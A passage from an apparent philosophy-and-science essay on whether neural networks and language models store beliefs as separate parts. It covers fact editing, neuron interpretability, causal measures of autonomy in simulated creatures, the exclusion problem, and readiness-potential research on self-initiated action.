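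This is their best reply, and it may be right about Network A, since no one has shown otherwise. But the two-weight example shows that it is wrong about some distributed networks. The Dallas experiment also comes close to addressing Clouseau's question, because suppressing the Texas features tests how much that route contributed alongside the shortcut. But those features are part of the active state, while the stored fact that Dallas is in Texas lies in whatever connections activate them when the prompt mentions Dallas.

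### Editing a single fact

Some early critics doubted that anyone could train a network like Network A on even a few thousand propositions. Language models have removed that doubt and are a much better place to look for the hidden encoding that Ramsey and colleagues worried about.

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a language model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer produced "Seattle". They then restored single internal states from a clean run, a form of patching, to see which brought the answer back. Some of the most influential states were in middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. The researchers then made a small, calculated change to the weights of one such layer. One edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower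 in Rome. The method treats the layer much like the two-weight example, as a store where one can change one answer while mostly preserving the others.

Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that where this kind of tracing located a fact was a poor guide to which layer to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had not located the fact. That makes sense if the answer passes through many layers before the output, since a change at almost any of them can override what came earlier. A successful edit in one layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there, so it may not be the discovery that Ramsey and colleagues said would undermine them.

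Edits also have side effects. In the two-weight example, the input (1, 0) overlaps with both stored questions, so removing the second fact unintentionally changed the output for this input from 2 to 1.5. In a language model, thousands of questions overlap with an edited one. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested editing methods under more realistic conditions than earlier work had used. The methods performed far worse than their developers had reported, and broke down after about a thousand successive edits.

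It can also be hard to tell whether an edit has removed anything. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So a model that stops giving an answer may still store the information, much as Henry might forget where the keys are and then remember an hour later. To show that a fact is separate, researchers would have to remove the information itself, not just the model's usual way of producing it, and leave the model's other knowledge intact.

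Ramsey and colleagues required the hidden encoding to be more than a mere possibility, and editing has met that standard. But it hasn't shown that a language model stores each fact in a separate part. Common sense doesn't require perfect separation either, since even people's beliefs don't come and go strictly one at a time. Egan notes that someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone has also forgotten that he unplugged something. An edit that changes closely related answers may therefore be doing what a change of belief should do, whereas one that damages unrelated answers is evidence against separate storage.

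### What the neurons of a language model do

Network A's hidden units had no clear meaning, and for years many researchers thought the same of most neurons in large networks. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers would have to separate those concepts before interpreting the network, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks the network's activity down into more readable features.

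In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

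Two technical papers reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace how a model computes its outputs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are sparse and predictable, and can be described briefly. This second paper is a companion to Cammarata's essay, and Cammarata co-wrote it with others at Goodfire.

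Sparsity here means that only a few neurons matter at a time. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, though the test left some of the model's neurons untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so an explanation of any one output may get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

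*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons active and what they add to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

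If these findings hold up, large language models don't meet one of the conditions in the 1990 argument, because many of their hidden units have a clear meaning. They may still meet the condition about distributed storage. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons to make a model answer a factual question wrongly. Most of those neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as distributed but still readable.

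One of the paper's examples shows that a neuron can have a single job without storing a single fact. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" when the prompt concerns either of two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The model's information about the Gospel is stored partly in the connections that make this neuron active when the prompt concerns the Gospel's author. A description of the neuron leaves out those connections, which may run through many other neurons that also serve other facts.

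Identifying active concepts is also not enough to identify a belief. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". A list of active neurons with one-word labels may not show which. Even a complete reading of the activity on one prompt would describe the active state, whereas Ramsey and colleagues were asking what the network stores when it isn't being queried.

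### Whether beliefs need parts of their own

Egan's main objection would apply even if no one ever found a separate encoding. She accepts that common sense treats beliefs and desires as inner causes and is committed to something like propositional modularity, but she denies that each belief must correspond to a separate piece of the underlying machinery. Ramsey and colleagues argue that because Network A has no such pieces, its representations of particular propositions cause nothing. This assumes that only a separate piece can be a cause, and Egan says they give no argument for that assumption.

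She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists can say that the gene causes the disease, even though its complicated chemical structure may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry. Something can therefore be a separate cause at one level of description even if it isn't separate at the level below.

Egan calls her view minimalism because it holds that the common-sense idea of belief includes very little about how beliefs work inside. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended a version of it in 1990. Part of Egan's evidence is that children as young as six or seven can explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, and nothing suggests that these children have opinions about how the brain stores them. Adults agree closely about what other people believe, even though they disagree about what a belief is or have no view on it.

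The philosopher Martin Davies argued that common sense asks for more. Someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried from his being a bachelor, and then does the same for Elmer, seems to use one grasp of the concept "bachelor" both times. Davies took this to require a single inner state that causes every such inference. In a distributed network, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar may be similar without having any part exactly in common. Egan replies that common sense assumes a shared ability and leaves science to find out what it consists of. The neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts suggests that some networks have shared parts anyway, though one shared part is less than Davies required.

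Egan seems right that Network A doesn't threaten the existence of beliefs. Her reply makes Alice's case easier to accept, but she doesn't explain how to decide it. If Alice went to the office only because she wanted to see her assistant, something about her must have been different from a case in which she went because of the e-mail, even if the difference was spread across her whole brain. The gene counts as a cause because people with and without it differ in whether they get the disease. We need the same kind of evidence for a belief in a network, and researchers can look for it by changing a pattern of activity, however widely it is spread, and checking what the model does.

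Even under minimalism, a system can behave as if it had beliefs without having any. Egan imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a person because Martian scientists move its limbs and speech organs by remote control. We could predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs to it, but the behaviour would come from the Martians' intentions, not from beliefs of its own. She makes the same point about someone who kills under hypnosis, whom a court would not convict of murder. On her view, successful prediction is strong evidence that a system has beliefs, but evidence about where the behaviour comes from can override it.

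## Simulated creatures and how much of an action is caused from within

In Egan's example, everything the robot does comes from the Martians. Most cases are less clear. When a driver brakes, the red light ahead and the memory of a recent fine may both contribute, and we might want to know how much each did. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied this question using simple creatures evolved in a computer simulation, each with a network of at most eight on/off nodes. They calculated how far a creature's inner nodes, rather than its sensors, caused each movement.

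They chose small networks because a complete record of a large one doesn't explain what it does. Engineers can record every parameter of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, and still not know why it made a particular move.

### Evolving a creature to catch blocks

The creatures live on a grid 35 units wide and 16 high. Blocks fall one at a time, drifting left or right, while a creature three units wide moves along the bottom. It catches a block if the two overlap when the block lands. A full network has two sensors, four hidden nodes and two motors. The sensors are at the creature's two ends, and each is on when a block is directly above it. One motor moves the creature left and the other moves it right. If both motors are on, or neither is, the creature stays still.

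Each population contained 100 creatures, whose genomes specified how their nodes connected and how each node responded to its inputs. In every generation, the creatures that handled more blocks correctly tended to leave more copies of themselves, with random mutations. Juel and colleagues ran 50 populations for 30,000 generations in each of three conditions. In the baseline condition, creatures with two sensors had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. In the one-sensor condition, creatures had the same task but only the left sensor. In the harder task, creatures with two sensors had to catch blocks one or four units wide and avoid blocks two or three units wide.

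Every condition requires some memory, because a creature can't tell from a single moment's input which way a block is drifting. The one-sensor and harder conditions require more memory, so Juel and colleagues expected hidden nodes to play a larger part in causing the creatures' movements in those conditions.

### Measuring the strength of a cause

The method comes from *What Caused What?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2019). It concerns single events. The aim is to find which nodes caused this motor to fire at this moment, not whether sensors generally affect motors. The calculation starts from the motor's state and works out how much that state narrows down what the other nodes were doing one step earlier. For a motor state *y* and a candidate cause *x*, the strength is

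α = log₂( *p*(*x* given *y*) / *p*(*x*) ),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of *x* before we know anything about the motor, with all earlier states equally likely. The result is in bits, and each bit stands for a doubling of the probability. The strongest candidate is the actual cause. If adding a node to a candidate doesn't make it stronger, the smaller candidate wins.

Suppose a motor fires only when a sensor and a hidden node are both on. The two nodes have four possible combinations, each with a probability of 1/4. If the motor fires, both nodes must have been on, so the probability of that combination rises from 1/4 to 1, which gives it a strength of log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits. The probability that the sensor alone was on, whatever the hidden node's state, rises only from 1/2 to 1, which gives 1 bit, and the same is true of the hidden node. The pair is the cause because its strength is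 greater than that of either node alone.

Now suppose the motor is off, the sensor is off and the hidden node is on. Three of the four input combinations leave the motor off, and the sensor is off in two of them. The probability that the sensor was off therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so its strength as a cause is log₂((2/3)/(1/2)) = 0.415 bits. The probability that the hidden node was on falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so that node is not a cause. The probability of the pair's actual combination rises from 1/4 to 1/3, which is also 0.415 bits. Since including the hidden node adds nothing, the sensor alone is the cause. *What Caused What?* gives the same 2 bits for the first case. It also gives 0.415 bits for the mirror image of the second case, in which a unit that needs only one active input is on because one of its inputs is on.

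To find the hidden nodes' share, Juel and colleagues divided each cause's strength equally among the nodes in it. When the motor fires, the sensor and the hidden node get 1 bit each, so the hidden share is 50 per cent. When the motor is off in the second case, the hidden share is zero. Because the share can vary between movements even when the wiring is the same, it has to be averaged over many movements to describe a creature.

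The measure assigns no share of the causation to the wiring, although every figure depends on it. If the motor needed only one active input and both were on, either input alone would have a strength of 0.415 bits, and the method would not determine which of them was the cause. Hall used this situation to show that a signal can help produce an effect that doesn't depend on it. "Caused from within" therefore has a narrow meaning here, because the measure compares two parts of the active state, the hidden nodes and the sensors, and treats the wiring as given.

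A movement can have up to three causes, one for each motor's state and one for the joint state of both motors. The joint state has its own cause only if it carries more information about the earlier nodes than its parts do separately. To test this, the method compares every permitted way of splitting the joint state and counts only the information lost in the split that loses the least.

Giving all earlier states equal weight is debatable, because it includes states that a creature might never be in. If the sensor were on only a tenth of the time, independently of the hidden node, and we weighted states by those frequencies instead, the strengths in the two cases above would be 4.3 and 0.07 bits rather than 2 and 0.415. *What Caused What?* defends equal weights by arguing that how often a situation arises doesn't affect what caused what within it. That seems right for identifying the causes,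 which are the same under both weightings in this example. But the strengths, and so any average of them, depend partly on a convention about how to weight states.

### Causes of causes

A hidden node's state has causes too, and those may lie outside the creature. Juel and colleagues therefore traced each movement back through time. They collected all the nodes in the direct causes of the motors' state, found the causes of those nodes' states one step earlier, and repeated this until only sensors were left or they had gone back 15 steps.

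Two versions of the motor example show how much tracing the causes further back can add. In the first, the hidden node copies the sensor's previous state, so the motor fires when the sensor has been on for two steps in a row. The hidden node accounts for half of the motor's direct cause, or 1 of 2 bits. One step further back, the sensor caused the hidden node's state with a strength of 1 bit, and the chain ends there. The hidden node therefore accounts for 1 of the 3 bits in the whole chain.

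In the second version, the hidden node switches on when the sensor does and then keeps itself on. Suppose the sensor turned it on long ago and then stayed off until the step before the motor fired. The direct cause is the same as before, but the hidden node's state traces back to its own earlier state, which adds 0.415 bits at each of the remaining 14 steps. The hidden node therefore accounts for about 6.8 of the 7.8 bits, or 87 per cent. Yet it has only stored one fact about the outside world, and the event that set it happened before the 15 steps.

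The arithmetic can't show whether a memory of this kind makes an action more the creature's own. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) leaves open whether memories of the environment should count towards a system's autonomy. One reason to count them is that a creature with a memory can respond to the same input in different ways. But a high share of internal causes doesn't show that an action began inside the creature.

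Juel and colleagues also note that philosophers still disagree about whether the causes of an event's causes are causes of the event. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a review of work on how specific a cause should be, gives the example of a boulder rolling towards a hiker. The boulder causes the hiker to duck, and ducking causes the hiker to survive, but it sounds wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. The same problem could arise at many points in a chain of 15 steps, so it is safer to read the chain as a history of the movement than as a list of its causes.

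### What the creatures' movements depended on

Only the one-sensor creatures had a higher share of hidden causes than the baseline creatures, both among the direct causes of their movements and in the longer chains of causes.

In the harder task, by contrast, the direct causes of the creatures' movements were weaker in total than in the baseline condition but included more nodes, and hidden nodes accounted for about the same share. In the longer chains, hidden nodes and sensors both contributed more than in the baseline condition, so the hidden nodes' share was again about the same. Both of the more demanding conditions produced longer and more varied chains than the baseline. Juel and colleagues suggest that the one-sensor creatures used memory to make up for the missing sensor, while the harder task required creatures to combine more information before choosing among the same few movements.

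There are two reasons for caution about the one-sensor result. First, only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations reached a success rate of 80 per cent, compared with 49 in the baseline condition and 48 in the harder task. Unless they stated otherwise, Juel and colleagues analysed only those 11, so they compared the most successful one-sensor creatures with nearly all of the others. Second, a one-sensor creature has at most four hidden nodes among the five that can affect its motors, while the others have four among six. If the nodes in each cause were a random sample, the hidden share would average 80 per cent in one-sensor creatures and 67 per cent in the others, even if both used their memory in the same way. This may account for part of the higher share in one-sensor creatures.

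The finding that the same movement can have different causes at different times is more secure, because it doesn't depend on comparing groups. Juel and colleagues show one creature moving right at two moments in a single trial. At the first, its left sensor was off and played no part in causing the movement, although it was connected to both motors. At the second, the sensor was also off, but its being off was part of the cause. A wiring diagram would have shown the same connections at both moments. *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) points out that in such creatures, too, probes can show that information is present but not that it is used.

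Juel and colleagues accept that the causal analysis partly repeats what the wiring shows, since creatures with more hidden connections will tend to have more hidden causes. But they point out that the density of connections to the motors hardly differed between conditions, while the strength of the sensors' and hidden nodes' contributions did.

In the later study, Albantakis asked whether creatures that perform equally well also have similar inner causes. She evolved creatures to follow a winding path. In some conditions, they had to learn during each trial which symbol meant left and which meant right. She then examined the 97 creatures that completed every path. Even among creatures evolved for the same task, the hidden nodes' share of the direct causes varied widely, so an observer couldn't have estimated it from their success. The share also didn't correlate with any of the other measures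 of autonomy she tested, such as how far a network's past states determine its later ones. She takes this to mean that the share captures an aspect of autonomy that the other measures don't, but the study doesn't rule out the possibility that the share may not measure autonomy at all.

### Whether the parts leave the whole anything to do

Juel and colleagues decided in advance which nodes made up the creature, and they acknowledge that a full account of agency would have to justify that choice. We also have to choose how finely to describe the system. A simulated creature runs on a chip, and we could look for the causes of its movements in the chip's switches, in its eight nodes or in something like a memory of where the block was. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) raises the same problem about a computer playing a video, where we could say that the chip's activity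 or the video-player program causes the picture on the screen.

Philosophers know this as the exclusion problem, and they have mostly discussed it in connection with minds. The argument, which is associated with the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, has roughly four steps:

1. The physical state of a person's brain is enough to produce the movement of their arm.
2. The person's decision to move the arm is not the same thing as that physical state, since a slightly different brain state could have been the same decision.
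3. If one thing is enough to produce an outcome, nothing distinct from it is a cause of that outcome.
4. So the decision did not cause the movement.

According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim did not accept that conclusion. He took it for granted that there are mental causes, so he rejected the view that mental states depend on physical states without being reducible to them.

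The third step is the exclusion principle, which can seem obvious. Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* illustrates it with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who points and shouts from a tower at dawn as lights come on and the courthouse clock booms. The boy thinks he is making it all happen. We know he isn't, because the clock's cogwheels were already enough to make it boom. But the boy's nerves and muscles were likewise enough to make his finger move, so by the same reasoning his decision to point had nothing to do with the movement.

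Yablo replies that a decision is more like a less specific version of the brain state, whereas the boy and the clock's cogwheels are separate things. Someone who speeds home also drives home, and the speeding and the driving can both cause their arrival. Similarly, if a pigeon pecks at a patch because it is crimson, nobody concludes that its being red made no difference.

### Causes that fit their effects

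This reply leaves open which description gives the real cause. To settle that, Yablo appeals to proportionality, the idea that a cause should contain enough to bring about its effect and nothing more. His best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, who sees a scarlet target and pecks. The proportional description of the cause is "red". "Scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at any other shade of red, and "coloured" is too general, since she would not have pecked at a green target.

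Yablo makes this precise with what he calls screening off. One candidate cause screens off another when the effect would still have occurred if the first had been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. He holds that something is a cause only if it screens off every more specific version of itself and no less specific version screens it off.

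The threshold unit with weights of 0.6 and a bias of −1 gives a numerical example. Suppose its inputs can take any value and both happen to be 1. With the second input held at 1, the unit fires whenever 0.6*x*₁ + 0.6 − 1 is above zero, that is, whenever the first input is above two-thirds. "The first input was exactly 1" is too specific a cause, because many other values would also have made the unit fire. "The first input was above zero" is too general, because an input of 0.5 would have given a sum of −0.1. The proportional cause is that the first input was above two-thirds.

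*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (List and Menzies 2008) reaches a similar result from the difference-making account of causation, concluding that the exclusion principle is true of some systems and false of others. James Woodward's example of a monkey that intends to reach for food shows how it could be false. Without the exact pattern of activity in its brain, the monkey would probably have had a slightly different pattern and the same intention, and it would still have reached. Without the intention, it would not have reached. The intention therefore made the difference to whether the monkey reached, rather than the exact pattern. If the movement had depended on the exact pattern, the pattern would have made the difference instead of the intention.

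This makes the question partly empirical, which is an advantage when the system is an artificial network. In the Dallas example, researchers could vary the exact activations while keeping the Texas features active. If the output remained "Austin", the Texas features would be a more proportional cause than any exact list of activations.

Critics have found several problems with proportionality. Sophie might also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain with an electrode. The cause that best meets the requirement to be no more specific than necessary would then be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or an electrode", which is hardly a better explanation than "a red target". Socrates' drinking hemlock seems to be a good cause of his death, even though another poison would also have killed him. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) objects that List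 and Menzies's way of judging what would have happened in other circumstances contains a free parameter that they don't explain.

Proportionality also fails to answer one version of the exclusion argument. An opponent can grant that the exact brain state made no difference and still insist that it was enough to produce the movement, which is all the third step requires. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that answering this opponent requires showing that the exclusion principle is false, and that proportionality can provide only part of that answer. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that anyone defending mental causes against exclusion should not rely on proportionality at all.

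Woodward defends a weaker version in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), treating proportionality as a matter of degree rather than a test that a causal claim must pass to be true. "The scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck" is true but omits that other reds would have worked too. "The target's being coloured caused it" is worse, because it falsely implies that she would also peck at colours other than red. This version avoids the problem with the Socrates example, since the hemlock still counts as a cause. It also drops the claim that the cause lies only at the higher level.

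In his later work, Woodward allows that a complete physical description could satisfy proportionality best of all, but he notes that in practice nobody has one. This concession matters more for artificial networks than for brains, because researchers have every weight and activation of a language model, though not the physics of the chip. They therefore can't defend a description in terms of features by saying that nothing finer is available. They have to show either that the finer detail makes no difference to the output or that people can't understand the explanation without leaving detail out.

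Exclusion also causes a problem for experiments. *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference* (Dijkstra and de Bruin, 2016) describes an argument by the philosopher Michael Baumgartner. To show that a mental state causes something, an experimenter should change it while keeping other possible causes fixed. But nobody can change a mental state without also changing the brain state that underlies it, so the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible.

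Woodward answers with a case about headaches. Suppose that alcohol makes a headache more likely, water makes it less likely, and the total amount of liquid also has an effect. An experimenter testing the effect of alcohol should keep the amount of water fixed, but can't keep the total fixed as well, because the total is by definition the sum of the two. Nobody would conclude from this that alcohol doesn't cause headaches. In Woodward's view, experimenters need to control for separate causes, but not for things that must change along with the one they are testing. This seems right. Without this rule, no experiment on a network's features could succeed, because the only way to change a feature is to change activations.

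### One creature at two levels

These arguments compare levels of description in the abstract. *A macro agent and its actions* (Albantakis and colleagues, 2020) compares them in a single creature, which the researchers described first as seven elements and then as the 72 logic gates that make up those elements. The creature makes the same movements under both descriptions.

The comparison uses integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts, as a whole, constrain one another's past and future states beyond what the separated parts would. The creature had a value of 0.213 when analyzed as seven elements and only 0.032 when analyzed as 72 gates. With seven elements, the joint action of the motors had its own cause, in addition to the causes of the individual motors' states. At the level of gates, the method finds only separate causes for parts of the action and none for the action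 as a whole.

This result directly challenges the exclusion argument, which assumes that a finer description includes every cause that a coarser one does. But the result depends on the method treating all states as equally likely at each level, which gives the two levels different probabilities. Suppose that an element is on only when two gates are both on. If the four combinations of gate states are equally likely, the element is on a quarter of the time, but if the element's own two states are equally likely, it is on half of the time. Some of the difference between the two levels may come from this change in probabilities. A defender of exclusion could therefore accept the figures and deny that they are evidence of a new cause.

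The approach also relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, a co-author of several of these papers, developed as a theory of consciousness. *What Caused What?* takes its five principles from that theory, including the rule that an event has at most one actual cause, though that cause can consist of several nodes. Other accounts of causation don't have this rule. When a motor needs both of its inputs and both are on, most of them count each input as a separate cause, while this method counts only the pair. Someone can use the method without believing anything about consciousness, but anyone who rejects the principles has no particular reason to accept the shares it assigns.

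Albantakis explains that, under the theory, any purely feedforward system has zero integrated information by construction. The theory counts a system as an integrated whole only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by it. In a feedforward system, the first parts receive nothing from the rest and the last parts send nothing back. By that standard, a language model is not a unified system within a single run, however sophisticated its output. The measure of causal strength doesn't have this limitation, and *What Caused What?* applies it to both feedforward and recurrent networks.

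### From eight nodes to a language model

The method is hard to apply to large networks. It requires working out how the network would respond from every possible state, including states that never arise in practice, and then comparing every group of nodes as a candidate cause. The six nodes that can affect a creature's motors have 64 possible states. The software could not complete an exhaustive analysis of 43 elements, which have almost nine trillion possible states. A single layer of 4,096 neurons would have more than 10¹²³³ states even if each neuron could only be on or off, and real activations take many values.

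For some kinds of unit, finding the cause doesn't require a search. *What Caused What?* proves that if a unit fires when at least *k* of its equally weighted inputs are on, the cause of its firing is always a set of exactly *k* active inputs. For example, a unit that needs three of its four inputs, and gets exactly three, fires because of those three. But the weights in a trained network are not equal, and a proof about one unit doesn't establish the joint causes of many. *What Caused What?* says that larger systems will need approximations that nobody had yet developed.

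Another option is to measure information instead of causes, using only a system's observed activity. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* does this for agents that learn by trial and error, estimating how far each relies on its surroundings and how far on its own internal state. Such measures are easier to calculate, but their results can differ from those of measures based on interventions. Albantakis calculated one measure of autonomy both ways for her path-following creatures, and the two versions correlated at 0.70. Among creatures evolved for the same task, the version based on observed activity barely varied while the version based on interventions varied a good deal, so observation alone would have missed many differences in how the creatures worked.

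## Actions that start without an outside trigger, in brains and in artificial networks

In the block-catching task, a creature's hidden nodes could be the main cause of a movement even if the creature was reacting to a block it had sensed a few steps earlier. Whether an action can begin inside a system is therefore a separate question. Neuroscientists have studied this question mostly in people, who often move without an immediate outside prompt, and call such movements self-initiated. The activity behind a movement is endogenous if it arises from the brain's own dynamics rather than being set off by a present outside stimulus.

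### Choosing when to stop waiting

Self-initiated movements are hard to study because telling people to act spontaneously is itself an instruction. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) used a task that gave people a reason to act but no signal telling them when. Participants watched randomly moving dots and waited for all of them to start moving left or right. Pressing the matching key then earned 2 pence. The wait varied unpredictably from 2 to 60 seconds, and participants could skip the rest of it by pressing both keys at once, which earned 1 penny and moved them on to the next trial. Because the session lasted an hour, long waits reduced how much they could earn.

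In alternate blocks of trials, the same people could skip only when a cross on the screen turned red. The researchers timed the red cross to match each participant's own earlier skips, in shuffled order, so that participants made the same movement at similar times in both kinds of block. The 22 participants in the analysis made an average of 108 voluntary skips, after waiting 7.3 seconds, and 106 cued skips, after 7.6 seconds.

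A voluntary skip had many outside causes, including the instructions, the payments and the length of the session, even though no event triggered it. The instructions also fixed which movement to make, so the participants decided only whether and when to skip.

Electrodes on the scalp showed a slow build-up of negative voltage before voluntary skips but not before cued ones. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered this build-up, called the readiness potential, in 1965, and for decades most researchers assumed it was the brain preparing a movement.

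### Noise that crosses a threshold

The physiologist Benjamin Libet made the readiness potential famous. He asked people to move whenever they liked while watching a fast clock, and to report what it showed when they first felt the urge to move. The readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity, began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people concluded that the brain initiates a movement unconsciously and that the feeling of intending to move comes afterwards.

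Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the build-up may not be preparation at all. In their model, a quantity *x* stands for activity in the motor system, and the person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. In each small time step Δ*t*, *x* changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*.

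*I* is a steady push towards moving, which comes from the person knowing they are supposed to move at some point. The leak, *k*, pulls *x* back down, more strongly the higher *x* gets. The model draws a new random number, *ξ*, at every step, and *c* scales it. Schurger and colleagues chose a push of 0.11, a leak of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298 to match how long people waited in Libet's task. They set *c* to 0.1 and used steps of one millisecond.

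Without the noise, *x* would rise to *I*/*k* = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance, and stay there, below the threshold, so the push alone never produces a movement. The noise makes *x* wander around 0.22 with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above 0.22, so sooner or later *x* crosses it. The random part of a single step is typically only about 0.003, so a crossing requires many small changes to add up. On average, a fluctuation shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in 1/*k* = 2 seconds.

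On this account, the average rises smoothly because of how researchers select their data. They line up the recordings at the moment of movement and look backwards, so they see only activity that ended up crossing the threshold. Likewise, someone who examined only the hours before floods would find the river rising every time, even if the rise began by chance. With the settings already fitted to people's waiting times, Schurger and colleagues' model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to 150 milliseconds before the movement.

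This changes what Libet's results imply. If the brain decides to move when its activity crosses the threshold, the decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, roughly when people report the urge to move. The earlier activity was not yet a decision, since a very similar fluctuation could have faded without any movement. The model removes the apparent gap between decision and urge, but it doesn't show that the conscious urge causes anything.

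Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by having participants do Libet's task again, with occasional, unpredictable clicks telling them to press the button at once. If activity is always fluctuating, it will sometimes be close to the threshold when a click arrives, and those responses should be quick. Voltage in the half-second before the click was in fact more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. Fast responses were also spread evenly over the trial, which counts against the alternative that people became readier to move as they waited.

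The researchers said only that the readiness potential could reflect spontaneous fluctuations. In *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025) describe the debate between "early-decision" and "late-decision" accounts as ongoing.

The skip experiment, which Schurger also worked on, suggests something in between. Khalighinejad and colleagues measured how much the recordings differed from one trial to the next. Over the last 1.5 seconds before the movement, the recordings became more alike, and more so before voluntary skips than before cued ones. The researchers set every recording to zero at the moment of the skip, which produced some of this convergence, but they did that in both conditions. They found no such difference between the two kinds of block when people responded to the dots, so the difference before skips probably wasn't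 a general effect of being free to skip.

To reproduce the convergence, the researchers let the amount of noise in the accumulator model, *c*, change as the movement approached. In the best fit, *c* fell by 0.03 before voluntary skips and rose by 0.02 before cued ones. The fitted push and leak were both lower for voluntary skips. In the model, these lower values make recordings vary more, so the drop in noise must be why they varied less. Random fluctuations may therefore still affect the timing, but a consistent process seems to reduce them first. Khalighinejad and colleagues leave open whether this process causes the experience of deciding to act or results from it.

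Researchers have not found a single place in the brain where self-initiated movements start. Sakata, Itoh and colleagues (2017), in *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation*, scanned 20 men who squeezed a ball whenever they felt like it, about twice a minute. Activity built up several seconds before each squeeze in visual and auditory areas as well as in areas that control movement, even though the men were looking at an unchanging cross. The researchers note that this buildup is only correlated with the movements.

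### A fly with nothing to look at

An experimenter can control what a fly sees much more strictly than what a person thinks about. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, measured the turns that tethered fruit flies tried to make in flight. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results*, a later analysis of the experiment, describes three groups of flies. One group flew inside an evenly lit, featureless white cylinder, where turning changed nothing they saw. The other two, used for comparison, could steer a pattern on the wall, a single stripe for one group and a uniform texture for the other.

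The flies in the blank cylinder kept turning left and right. The timing of their turns had a fractal order, with similar patterns over short and long periods, and didn't look like random noise. Maye and colleagues compare this timing to Lévy flights, a type of movement that mixes many short moves with a few very long ones.

The white wall was a stimulus, but it never changed, so it can't by itself explain why the fly turned at one moment rather than another. Something in the fly must have affected the timing. The fractal order also suggests that the fly's brain doesn't simply pass random noise on to its wings.

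A study of mice also provides some evidence against a purely random source. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, researchers recorded activity across the cortex while mice pulled a lever for water whenever they chose. From this activity, the researchers could predict a pull 3 to 5 seconds ahead. With the settings that Schurger and colleagues used for people, a fluctuation keeps only about 14 per cent of its size after four seconds, so it would help little in predicting a movement that far ahead. Fluctuations may last longer in mice, but the result is at least a reason to look for slower causes.

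### Why an agent might have to start something

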